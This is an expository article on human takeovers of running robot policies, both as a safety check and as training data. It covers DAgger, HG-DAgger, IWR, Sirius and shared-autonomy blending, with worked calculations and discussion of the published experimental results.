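# Human takeovers of running robots as a safety check and as training data

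## What it means to take over from a running robot

In a human takeover, a person who has been watching a robot steers it for a time in place of its control program. Developers of robot arms, humanoid robots and self-driving cars rely on takeovers because the person may stop a mistake before it does harm, and a recording of what the person did can later help train the program.

*Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes an episode in which a robot arm tries to put away a mug but its gripper misses. An operator takes control and corrects the motion, and the arm then finishes the task without help. On the two-armed robot built for *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the operator would do this with a virtual-reality hand controller. Pressing a button on its side makes the gripper follow the hand, and releasing the button returns the arm to its learned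 program. The software measures hand movement from the controller's position when the button is pressed, so the operator doesn't have to line up hand and gripper first.

The policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses, in this case three camera images and the state of the arms, into its next movements. The person with the button is the supervisor, and the time between pressing and releasing it is an intervention, or takeover. Images and commands travel through Hu and colleagues' system 60 times a second, and each round, about 17 milliseconds, is a control cycle. The policy plans 60 commands at once, a full second of movement, in a batch called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first 30 before the policy processes new images and plans again. A bad plan can therefore run for half a second before a new image can change it, unless the supervisor presses the button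 first.

### Why copied skills drift

Most such policies come from behaviour cloning. People operate the robot remotely through many successful runs, and the system records each observation o together with the action a that the person chose. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log π(a | o) over the recording. This is ordinary prediction from examples, except that a robot's actions determine what its sensors pick up next.

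Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the expert visited, its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can reach T²ε, rather than Tε. This is because the first mistake can take the robot into states that no demonstration covers, where ε no longer describes its behaviour and, in the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, recorded demonstrations of roughly ten seconds at 50 commands a second, so T is about 500. With ε at one in 10,000, the policy would average 0.05 mistakes per run if that rate held in every state, while the worst-case bound is 25.

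Ross and colleagues also saw this happen in two video games. They trained a steering program on a human player's laps around a kart track that floats in space, and training on more laps did not make the kart fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The program trained to copy it often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed stuck.

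T²ε is a worst case, and later papers show that error can grow more slowly or much faster with task length, depending on the assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that cloning with the logarithmic objective above can avoid any dependence on task length, provided that one normalises the total payoff of a run and keeps the class of candidate policies simple enough. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers continuous movements, such as those of robot arms. It shows that a smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from expert data can err far more in operation than on that data, by a factor that grows exponentially with task length, even where disturbances die out by themselves. Neither theorem gives the drift of a particular arm.

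Action chunks are one way around the discouraging result. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, chunks that are long enough keep the accumulated error bounded however long the task. Zhao and colleagues were among the first to use chunks in their present form. Their average success on simulated two-arm tasks rose from 1% with one command per plan to 44% with 100, which they explained by reasoning that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. Nearly every large robot policy since then has used chunks. However, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that this explanation fails. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that issued single commands, each from an observation several steps old, did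 at least as well as the chunked one. Part of the reason is that the human demonstrators reacted late, so an older image predicts their action better than the current one does.

Robot arms that act in chunks can still drift away from the situations covered by their training data. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes arms that have done so and keep producing smooth chunks that no longer fit the scene. A supervisor who waits for the arm to hesitate or jerk may well take over too late.

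### Labels from where the learner goes

The answer that Ross and colleagues gave was to collect the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches. Their method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The first round is plain behaviour cloning. From the second round on, the current policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for every state along the way, and these pairs join all the earlier data before the next round of training. The expert can also share the driving, according to the rule

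executed policy = β · expert + (1 − β) · current policy

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes the choice between expert and policy as a weighted coin toss at each time step, in which the robot executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise. β usually starts at 1 and must shrink so that its average over the rounds tends to zero. In Mario, halving β every round gave a slightly better result than dropping it to zero after the first round (an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980). In the kart game, β dropped to zero after the first round, and after 15 rounds of one lap each the kart no longer fell off the track.

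With enough rounds, the guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε plus a constant, where ε now refers to the states that the learner reaches. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over at the next step. It stays small if the expert can recover within a few steps. If the expert cannot recover, u can grow in proportion to T, and the guarantee then grows with T² again.

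Kelly and colleagues explain why people, unlike planning algorithms, are bad at labeling states. When β is zero, the person's steering has no effect, and people need to feel the result of their steering to steer well. When β is between zero and one, control switches back and forth, the machine seems to lag, and people start to overcorrect. HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of the method, therefore lets the person decide when to take control and keep it without interruption until handing it back.

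### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is an unbroken stretch, within a task that a policy is already carrying out, during which the supervisor's commands replace the policy's. Kelly and colleagues write the executed command as g · human + (1 − g) · policy, where g is either 0 or 1. The stretch begins when control passes to the person and ends when control returns to the policy or the episode stops. Tang and Zhi cut their recordings at these points. The policy may keep computing in the background, as it does in their system, as long as its commands do not reach the motors. A handover counts as an intervention whether a person or software starts it. In Tang and Zhi's system, software passes the arm to the operator once the policy's plans stop resembling those from past successes.

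An emergency stop is not an intervention, because it cancels the policy's commands without replacing them. It may be the better safety measure, but its recording contains no movement to copy. Full remote operation, which people use to record demonstrations, is not an intervention either, because there is no running policy to replace. Nor is approving a plan, which happens before the robot carries it out. The approver can reject a bad plan but can't respond when a cup slips halfway through the task. (Screening can also miss bad plans. The automatic filter in AutoRT, a data-collection system that Gao and colleagues review, rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe task proposals.) Giving advice doesn't put a person in control, because the robot's software makes the final decision and can reject the suggestion.

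*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) is a borderline case. It gives the operator of a robot hand two modes: a full takeover, in which human input dominates, and a "copilot" mode, in which the policy stays primary and the person adds small corrections. The takeover mode meets the definition if the human's commands completely replace the policy's. The copilot mode is another kind of shared autonomy because it mixes the two sets of commands.

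Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug too high above the table, and someone pushes it down. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that standard controllers treat such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm behaves like a spring attached to its planned path. It yields while the person pushes and goes back when the person lets go, so the person has to push again and again. The motion depends on the sum of the robot's and the person's torques. Because the robot's torque never drops out, the push is not an intervention, however hard it is and even if it prevents a spill. The same push would count on an arm that goes limp when touched. It is a little awkward that the definition depends on the controller and ignores what the person meant, but this does allow it to be checked against a log.

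A takeover counts even if it starts after the robot has broken a mug, because the definition concerns who controls the robot and doesn't require success. A failure also doesn't always cause harm. When the policy of Hu and colleagues fails to scoop up a burger with a spatula, the operator can move the arm back and try again without losing anything, whereas a broken mug can't be undone. A count of takeovers includes both cases, so it doesn't measure how many harms were prevented.

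### Two uses that can come apart

A human takeover can prevent immediate harm and also provide data for improving the robot's policy later. Developers now rely heavily on the second benefit. *π*0.6* (2025) presents a policy that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes from its own runs, feedback on how they went, and human takeovers. This training roughly halved its failures. Takeovers account for only part of that improvement, because they corrected mistakes while the robot's own runs refined the details. The method still needs people to intervene, label outcomes and reset the scene. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to a humanoid robot for shops, whose operator takes over only when the robot behaves erratically or starts to fail.

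A takeover that prevents damage can be poor training data. Suppose the supervisor pulls the arm back just before it knocks over a glass. A policy that copies the movement learns to retreat, but it still has no example of how to reach past a glass. For this reason, Gao and colleagues want records to separate protective withdrawals from demonstrations that get the task going again. Tang and Zhi train only on takeovers from runs that ended in success, so they leave out a takeover that prevented a collision if the run later failed. If the robot merely complies with a correction, as under ordinary shared control, its long-term behaviour does not change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) makes this point about physical pushes.

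Even a takeover that completes the task may teach the robot less than it could. Hu and colleagues observed that operators tend to continue the task from whatever odd position the robot is in, which forces the policy to learn a new skill in an unfamiliar place. They asked operators to return the arm to a familiar position first and then finish the step. After training on five hours of data, including the initial demonstrations, their robot hung shirts successfully in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system from another group reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two set-ups were not identical, but the method also beat training on ordinary takeover data on their own robots.

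It also matters how far a takeover moves the robot from its usual states. According to *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance* (2026), takeovers often cause abrupt jumps into states unlike those the policy reaches by itself. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) raises the same concern about long stretches of human control, but notes that methods built on them tend to do well in practice. The mismatch seems to be a drawback that good data can outweigh.

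In the reverse case, the supervisor takes over too late to prevent damage but still produces useful training data. After the mug is broken, for example, the supervisor might show the arm how to recover from an awkward reach, which improves the next policy. Such recoveries are rare in ordinary demonstrations. Hu and colleagues found one in only 3.68% of the episodes they sampled from DROID, a large robot dataset. But late takeovers can also harm training, because some methods treat every moment without a takeover as approved. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) examines what happens to these methods when the supervisor is distracted.

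A policy's improvement from takeovers is therefore weak evidence that the person watching it kept anyone safe. Safety depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful errors that the supervisor stops before they do harm. Takeover records supply at most the numerator of that fraction, because an error that nobody reacted to leaves no takeover behind. Gao and colleagues caution that fewer interventions need not mean a better robot if failures rise at the same time. Ten timely takeovers in a day could mean that the supervisor stopped all of ten harmful errors, or only ten of a hundred.

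## Mixing commands or handing over control

Many systems let the person and the robot steer at the same time, adding their commands together in some proportion, rather than handing over control completely. This makes corrections gentler and may make them better training data. But a person with only partial control may be unable to stop the robot, and it's harder to tell afterwards what the person did and what the robot did.

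### The blending rule

Both arrangements are forms of shared autonomy, and one formula covers them:

executed command = a · human command + (1 − a) · robot command

The commands are typically gripper velocities, and a is the person's share, between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the person drives the robot remotely, and at a = 0 the robot acts alone. A takeover is the special case in which a jumps from 0 to 1 and later back. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that several older assistance techniques fit the same formula. (Dragan, Srinivasa and most later researchers write α for the robot's share, so their α is 1 − a here.) Blending executes the weighted average of the two commands, whereas DAgger's similar-looking β weights a coin toss that picks one whole command to execute at each step.

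The hard part is choosing *a*. In assistive robotics, the person steers all the time and the robot helps with whatever the person is reaching for, so the robot's share depends on how confident the software is about the goal. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, an earlier study by Dragan and Srinivasa, used the confidence measure c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the user's arm position to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence drops to zero. In their "timid" mode, the robot's share rises with c up to a ceiling, so the person always keeps some control. In the "aggressive" mode, the robot takes control as soon as c passes a threshold. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) follows the same principle but estimates the goal with a probabilistic model, and its controller shifts gradually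 between remote operation and full autonomy.

### Inferring the goal from the person's commands

Distance is a crude guide to what someone wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use the person's commands as evidence instead. They assume that people steer fairly efficiently, so a sequence of commands ξ becomes exponentially less likely the more it costs as a way of reaching goal g: p(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−cost of ξ for g). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

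p(g | ξ) = p(ξ | g) · p(g) / Σ p(ξ | g′) · p(g′)

where the sum runs over all possible goals g′. Suppose the software starts at 90% for a glass and 10% for a box, and the person pushes the joystick towards the box. If each push is three times as likely from someone who wants the box, two pushes bring the odds from 9:1 to even, and four bring them to 1:9.

The software should infer the person's goal only from their commands. If it used the arm's path, which the robot helps to steer, every assisted movement towards the glass would make the glass seem a more likely goal, and a wrong estimate would reinforce itself.

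Many systems then help with the single most probable goal. The trouble, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out, is that no goal may stand out until the person has almost reached it, so the help comes late. Their alternative scores each possible movement m by its expected cost over all goals:

Q(m) = Σ p(g) · Q_g(m)

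Q_g(m) is the cost of finishing the task if the robot makes movement m now and the goal is g. Solving the problem exactly is intractable because it requires planning for everything that future commands might reveal. Hindsight optimisation avoids this by assuming that the goal will become known at the next step. The robot can then move forward when all the objects lie ahead, even without knowing which one the person wants. An extra cost penalises movements that differ greatly from the person's command.

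Ten people with robotics experience tried this on a robot arm they steered with two joysticks. They grasped objects faster and with less input than when the robot blended towards a single predicted goal. But they felt more in control with the single-goal method and tended to prefer it, though the difference in preference was not statistically significant. Some spent much of their time pushing against the robot.

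*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes software that works without a list of goals. It learns by trial and error how good each action is, given the scene and the person's input. It then rules out actions much worse than the best one and executes the remaining action closest to the person's command.

### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose a glass and a box stand 40 cm apart, and the gripper is on the line between them, 10 cm from the glass. The person wants the box. The software simply picks the nearest object, so the robot heads for the glass at 10 cm per second. If D is 40 cm and the robot's share equals its confidence, that share is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, which leaves a = 0.25. The person pushes the joystick all the way towards the box, which commands 10 cm per second in that direction. The result is

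0.25 · 10 + 0.75 · (−10) = −5 cm per second

so the gripper keeps approaching the glass. To hold it still, the person would have to command 30 cm per second, three times what the joystick allows. It also gets worse with time, because confidence grows as the gripper gets closer. At 5 cm from the glass, a has fallen to 0.125 and the gripper is moving at 7.5 cm per second. It hits the glass after about 1.4 seconds, with the joystick at full deflection the other way throughout.

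Limiting the robot's share changes the outcome. If the share can't exceed 0.4, the gripper moves towards the box at 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2 cm per second. It reaches the midpoint in five seconds, after which the box is the nearest object and the robot starts to help. With a full takeover, the person would reach the midpoint in one second.

Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013) give a longer account of the study that compared the timid and aggressive modes in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*. Eight students steered a robot with their own arm movements. In half the tasks, the robot headed for the wrong object until the student's arm position was closer to the right one. Those tasks took 30 seconds longer on average. The timid mode was faster when the robot was wrong, and the aggressive mode was faster on hard tasks when the robot was right. Dragan and colleagues estimate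 that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This figure is rough because the study had only eight participants, and it counts only lost time. The threshold would presumably be much lower if a wrong movement could break something.

Some of the students followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they were no longer in control. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) notes that users usually can't see the robot's estimate of their goal, so they may not know what it is about to help with. This is a problem when takeovers serve as a safety check, because someone who thinks they are already steering has no reason to take over.

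Newer systems often blend the person's commands with those of a general-purpose policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction, so the software no longer has to guess the goal. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of setting the policy's share of the command while a person is steering. The share was fixed at half, set to zero so that the person took over fully, or varied with the angle θ between the two commands. The third method sets the policy's share to 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), which is 99.75% when both commands point the same way, 50% when they are at a right angle and 0.25% when they are opposed.

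In simulation, 14 people succeeded in 44% of trials when their commands and the policy's were mixed in fixed equal shares, which was no better than driving the robot without help. The success rate was 65.5% with takeover and 75% with the agreement-based version. One of the two tasks required people to push against the policy for a long time, and with equal shares two opposite full commands cancel out. On a real arm, the equal mix succeeded in 64.3% of trials, compared with 34.5% without help and 77.4% with takeover. The policy alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials in both settings.

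Blending by a fixed amount therefore seems weakest when the policy is persistently wrong, which is the case a supervisor is there to handle. The agreement-based version avoids this problem by becoming a takeover when the commands conflict. But it ignores how hard the person pushes, so someone can't use a gentle push to slow the arm while keeping it moving in the same direction.

### The argument from perceived lag

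Kelly and colleagues also objected that shared control spoils the recording. Their first premise, that people steer by feedback, rests on earlier research and is hardly controversial.

Kelly and colleagues' next premise is that shared or switching control feels like lag. They cite studies in which people were sensitive to small delays, and research on pilots, who tend to respond more strongly when they know that a control system is altering their inputs. The pilot and the system can then counteract each other. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether their own drivers felt any lag.

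They conclude from this that the driver's behaviour changes and the recorded actions become worse examples. They did not test this step directly either. Testing it would require comparing the same driver in the same situations with and without the switching.

The researchers did test the final driving policies. The DAgger policy became unstable in later rounds of training. They had started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round the car carried out the driver's command at only about 44% of steps. They "hypothesize" that perceived lag had begun to affect the driver's labels. That is a reasonable guess, but HG-DAgger also records people in different situations, since it keeps only the stretches in which they are recovering from trouble. That difference alone could produce a better policy.

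The joystick study by Javdani and colleagues also offers some support for the conclusion. One participant learned to let the robot do most of the work and never gave any input along one axis, because the assistance always moved the arm correctly along it. A policy that copied this person's joystick commands would never learn to move the arm along that axis. So people change their behaviour under shared control, whether or not they feel any lag.

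### Small corrections to a running policy

When the robot is pressing on something, a person who takes over can't instantly reproduce the force the policy was applying. The arm may therefore lurch when control changes hands, and the lurch ends up in the training data. To avoid this, *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy running and lets the person nudge the arm by a handle near the gripper. In this system, CR-DAgger, the arm yields like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about a centimetre off its plan. The person can feel through the handle where the policy is steering and add only the correction needed. Like the push on the arm with the coffee mug, this isn't a takeover in the strict sense.

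A button on the handle marks when a correction starts and ends, and a sensor measures the contact forces. Xu and colleagues use these recordings to train a small second network that adds corrections to the original policy, which stays unchanged. The original policy plans once a second from images and arm positions. The second network runs 50 times a second, also receives the force readings, and predicts how hard the robot should press.

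They tried this on flipping books upright on a shelf and threading a belt around two pulleys. The original policies, each trained on 150 demonstrations, succeeded in 40% and 20% of trials. After 50 episodes with corrections, the success rates were 100% and 70%. They also collected takeovers through the same handle with the stiffness set to zero, so the policy had no influence. The same kind of network did 45 percentage points worse on the books and 30 points worse on the belt when trained on that data. It sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fingers back before the book was standing.

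The result for the books is convincing, but the one for the belt is less so. Each method had only 20 trials, and two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as 14 successes to 8 about one time in nine. Xu and colleagues also tried two versions of the second network and reported the better one for each task. On the belt, the other version reached 25%. Force sensing accounts for part of the gain, because the best method without it was 45 points behind on the books and 20 on the belt. The method worked only when they trained the second network once, on all the corrections together. When they updated it in several small rounds, as DAgger would, people had to make larger and larger corrections and the final policy failed every time.

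*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests blending more directly. The policy acts alone until the person intervenes, and then the software blends the two commands. The person's share of control rises when the commands disagree, when the scene is unlike the training data, or when the person pushes harder. On average, each side had about half the control. Two of the researchers supplied the corrections for the main experiments. After five rounds, the policy trained on blended corrections succeeded in 50% of trials at scooping almonds, against 15% for one trained on takeovers. The success rates for putting a can in a cupboard were 70% and 40%. On a simpler simulated task, both methods levelled off at around 90%.

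Smith and colleagues also had 14 novices use both methods. The robot's commands changed less abruptly with blending, but the novices did not rate it as smoother, and the data favoured no difference in ratings. The novices finished faster with blending and spent less time intervening. This counts against extending the lag argument to every kind of shared control, although it is little evidence about DAgger's random switching, which the study did not test. The novices' data improved the policies much less than the researchers' data did.

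Another result fits the concern Kelly and colleagues raised. In a simulated coffee task, Smith and colleagues executed the blended commands but trained a policy only on the human's part of them. This policy succeeded in 5% of runs after two rounds and 23% after three, compared with 15% and 27% for the policy trained on the blend. This is probably because a person's command under blending makes sense only together with the robot's. In the example with the glass, the person would have to command 30 cm per second towards the box to hold the gripper still. A policy that copied this command would send the arm across the table instead.

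How well blending works as a safety check depends heavily on how quickly the person can get control back. Smith and colleagues measured the time from the start of an intervention until the arm moved within 20% of the direction and speed the person commanded. The median was 0.15 seconds for a takeover, 0.20 seconds for their method and 1.15 seconds for a fixed half-and-half blend. CR-DAgger is more limited by design, because its interface lets the person influence the policy without overriding it completely. That is fine for aligning a belt, but I would not count on it to stop an arm that is about to crush something.

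### Letting software decide who drives

Even with full control, people drive robots imperfectly because they get tired, they may not know the interface, and a slow network can delay their commands. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan therefore rely less on the person's movements and more on the person's judgement. Their system, AGSA, never mixes the person's commands with the robot's. A separate learned program, the gating agent, decides when to ask the person to drive. The person then drives for a fixed number of steps and rates whether the request was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than the previous one. These ratings train the gating agent.

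The policy receives a penalty of −1 for the action just before each request and zero for its other actions, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to requests. It doesn't copy the person's driving, but that driving still helps by bringing the vehicle to a place where the policy can continue.

Xue and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with students who were new to it, and added random delays to the controls. AGSA's policy completed 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for the best method that needs constant human monitoring. The students were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, rather than all of them. There were also slightly fewer safety violations during training (51 against 63). In the test drives, however, AGSA's policy had more violations per drive (5.8 against 3.9), perhaps in part because it drove further.

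They also prove that person and policy together perform at least as well as the better of the two alone, minus a penalty of 2ε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest error in the learned model of the person's preferences, and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the penalty is 20,000ε, so the guarantee is of little use unless the model is almost perfect. Another weakness is that the person rates the gating agent's requests but doesn't have to watch the rest of the drive, so a danger that the agent misses may go unnoticed.

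### What ends up in the log

In a takeover, a single flag at each step records whether the person or the policy was in control, so HG-DAgger can train on the person's steps. AGSA's log is equally clear about who acted, but software triggers its requests for help, so the handovers may not coincide with the moments when a person would have noticed a problem.

When commands are blended, the log must include both commands and the value of a at every step, because the executed command alone doesn't show what each side did. If the shares are equal and the arm stands still, neither side may have given a command, or both may have pushed as hard as they could in opposite directions. CR-DAgger stores the policy's commands, the person's corrections and the forces. The forces matter because the arm's position alone includes the effect of the person's hand, which won't be there when the robot works by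 itself.

Interventions are also harder to count when commands are mixed. Zhou and colleagues report that people were in control 45.4% of the time when the real arm used a fixed half-and-half mix, but this figure counts every moment when the person's command exceeded a tiny threshold. A light touch counts as much as a hard push, and in both cases the policy still supplied half of the movement command.

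An error that the person caught can also be missing from the record. In the example where the robot's share stops at 0.4, the gripper drifts away from the glass at 2 cm per second. If only the motion is logged, this looks like a slow but uneventful reach for the box, although the robot's own command would have driven the gripper into the glass within a second.

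## Takeovers as demonstrations: HG-DAgger and its successors

If the log records who was in control at each step, a takeover can go into the training data like any other demonstration. HG-DAgger did this in 2018, and most later methods for learning from takeovers build on it. They differ mainly in how they use the long stretches of the recording in which nobody took over. The resulting policies are much better, in one case after less than a minute of human corrections. But the experiments mostly test the finished policy by itself, so they don't measure how many errors the person stopped during training.

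### The permitted set and the gate

HG-DAgger uses a gate, g, to give control to either the person or the policy. The gate is 0 and the policy has control while the state x is in the permitted set P, Kelly and colleagues' term for the states the person considers safe. When x is outside P, the gate is 1 and the person has control.

The person acts on x, the full situation, but the policy receives only o, the part of it that the sensors measure.

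As in DAgger, the dataset starts with ordinary demonstrations and grows with each round. The current policy drives until the person sees the vehicle leave P. The person then takes over and steers it back to a safe and stable position. The software stores the pair (o, human action) only for steps at which g was 1.

Because the stored pair contains o rather than x, a takeover can teach the policy an action that the observation doesn't justify. If a driver swerves to avoid a dog that the sensors missed, the recording shows a swerve on an empty road.

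P exists only in the driver's judgement, and the only record of it is the moment when they take over. In theory, g changes to 1 as soon as the state leaves P, but a real driver may notice the danger late or miss it altogether. g then stays at 0 in a dangerous state, and the log looks the same as for safe driving. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit settings where the expert can't quickly spot danger and react to it. This is a serious restriction because the method relies on the expert to keep training safe.

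### Doubt as a warning sign

The finished policy drives without the person, so Kelly and colleagues wanted an estimate of P that software could compute. Their policy is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose a steering angle and a speed. The networks should agree in situations that the training data cover well and diverge elsewhere. The "doubt" combines the variances of the two proposals:

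doubt(o) = √(v_steering² + v_speed²)

If the variances are 0.03 and 0.04, for example, the doubt is 0.05.

Each time the person takes over, the software logs the doubt at that moment. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of these entries, so after 40 takeovers it is the mean of the last ten. The mean excludes earlier entries because they come from policies that differ a lot from the final one. States with a doubt of τ or less make up the estimated permitted set.

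An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, already used disagreement between networks to decide when the policy was allowed to drive, but it came with no rule for choosing the threshold. Taking the threshold from people's behaviour is a sensible way to set it. But because τ is a mean, the doubt was below τ in some of those last takeovers, perhaps half, so the estimate counts some situations as safe even though they were bad enough for the driver to step in.

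Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy, but they suggested that a later system could use it to pass control to a more cautious controller.

### The driving experiment

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with a car about every 30 metres in a random lane. The policy received seven numbers, including the speed, the heading and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Kelly and colleagues trained a first policy on 10,000 labelled steps of human driving. They then continued with behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger for five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer labels because the policy was mostly driving safely by then.

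In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, as measured by both collisions and road departures. The threshold was tested by starting the trained policy from similar positions inside and outside the estimated permitted set. The policy collided about once every 1,650 metres when started inside the set and about once every 133 metres when started outside, or 12 times as often. Road departures were 20 times as frequent from outside and lasted 3.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds from inside.

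So doubt does carry information about risk. But even when the policy started in the region that the method marks as "safe", it had a collision every 1,650 metres. With one obstacle every 30 metres, that means it hit about one car in 55.

In the test on a real road, the obstacles and lane markings existed only in software. One driver, who could see the simulated road, took over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel and returned control with a button. A second person, the safety driver, watched the actual car, so the person whose takeovers trained the policy was not responsible for preventing a real crash. The team had to interrupt test drives when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area.

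The table gives the results for the first 5,000 samples from each policy.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues say that the sample is too small for much statistical significance. The reported rates imply that the first two policies drove about a kilometre each. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average would still drive a kilometre without colliding 37% of the time, so the difference between one collision and none means very little. The six road departures under behaviour cloning are harder to attribute to chance, but they don't show whether HG-DAgger is better than DAgger. The simulation is better evidence for that comparison.

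### Keeping the robot's own steps

Driving tolerates small errors because many slightly different steering angles keep a car on the road, but when a robot puts a pod into a coffee machine, a small deviation makes the pod hit the rim. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, call steps like this bottlenecks. They reasoned that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and let go once it is through, so a takeover would show both where the difficult part is and how to do it.

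They also saw a problem in HG-DAgger's rule that only human-controlled steps enter the data. If training leaves out everything the robot did well, the next policy may behave quite differently from the current one, make new mistakes, and not reach the places where the person's corrections would help. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), therefore keeps the robot's steps too, and draws half of each training batch from the takeovers and half from everything else. If a dataset contains 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human ones, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step.

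Mandlekar and colleagues justify this with a model of what the person is doing. In the model, the person uses takeovers to shape the distribution of recorded runs, q, so as to maximise

average of log(payoff) under q − KL(q ‖ policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the runs the policy would produce alone. In this model, a takeover is worthwhile if it raises the payoff enough to offset the increase in KL. Training then fits the policy to q, and the two steps alternate. This gives a reason to include the robot's steps, since leaving them out would move q far from the policy. But the half-and-half rule doesn't follow from the model. The researchers chose that rule because it worked well, and they didn't test whether people actually take over in the way the model describes.

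In the experiments, all simulated, operators watched a video stream in a web browser and moved the arm with a smartphone. They started with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of takeovers. Each round ended when the number of human-controlled steps reached about a third of the number in the initial demonstrations, so every method received the same amount of human control.

| Training data | Threading a rod through a ring (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
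|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, HG-DAgger did no better than an equal amount of ordinary demonstration. Adding the robot's steps without balancing them didn't help either (74.7%). IWR did better even when Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on the data collected with HG-DAgger, reaching 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. IWR's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from how it uses the data rather than from better takeovers. The percentages are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many saved versions of each policy, but this applies to every method in the table.

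When one operator gathered all the takeovers in a single large round instead of over several rounds, the result was about the same for threading and about 7 points lower for coffee.

### Weighting steps by who acted

IWR has a weakness that follows from its own logic. Among the robot's steps are the ones that went wrong and made the person take over, and the next policy learns to copy those as well. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deal with this in a system called Sirius. It sorts all steps into four classes: demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot steps, and robot steps just before a takeover. Training then multiplies the log-probability of each recorded action by

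weight = desired share of the class / actual share of the class

The desired share is always 50% for takeovers and zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest. Suppose the data are 20% demonstrations, 60% ordinary robot steps, 10% takeovers and 10% steps just before a takeover. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a takeover step, 1 for a demonstration step and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for an ordinary robot step.

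The system ignores the last 15 robot actions before each takeover. Liu and colleagues chose this number because their operator took about two seconds on average to react to a mistake, which is roughly the time the robot needs for 15 actions. HG-DAgger's gate has no such delay. A slower operator would leave some of the mistakes in the training data, and a faster one would cause the software to throw away good steps. (The timing of takeovers can also teach the robot in other ways.)

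Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool on a small hook, and on two real ones, putting gears on shafts and packing coffee pods. The operators gave 30 to 80 demonstrations per task and then supervised three rounds of work. At the end, the policies' success rates were 8% higher than those of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm. The gap on the real arm is less certain because, for each method, they trained one policy, tried each saved version five times, and then ran the most promising one 32 times.

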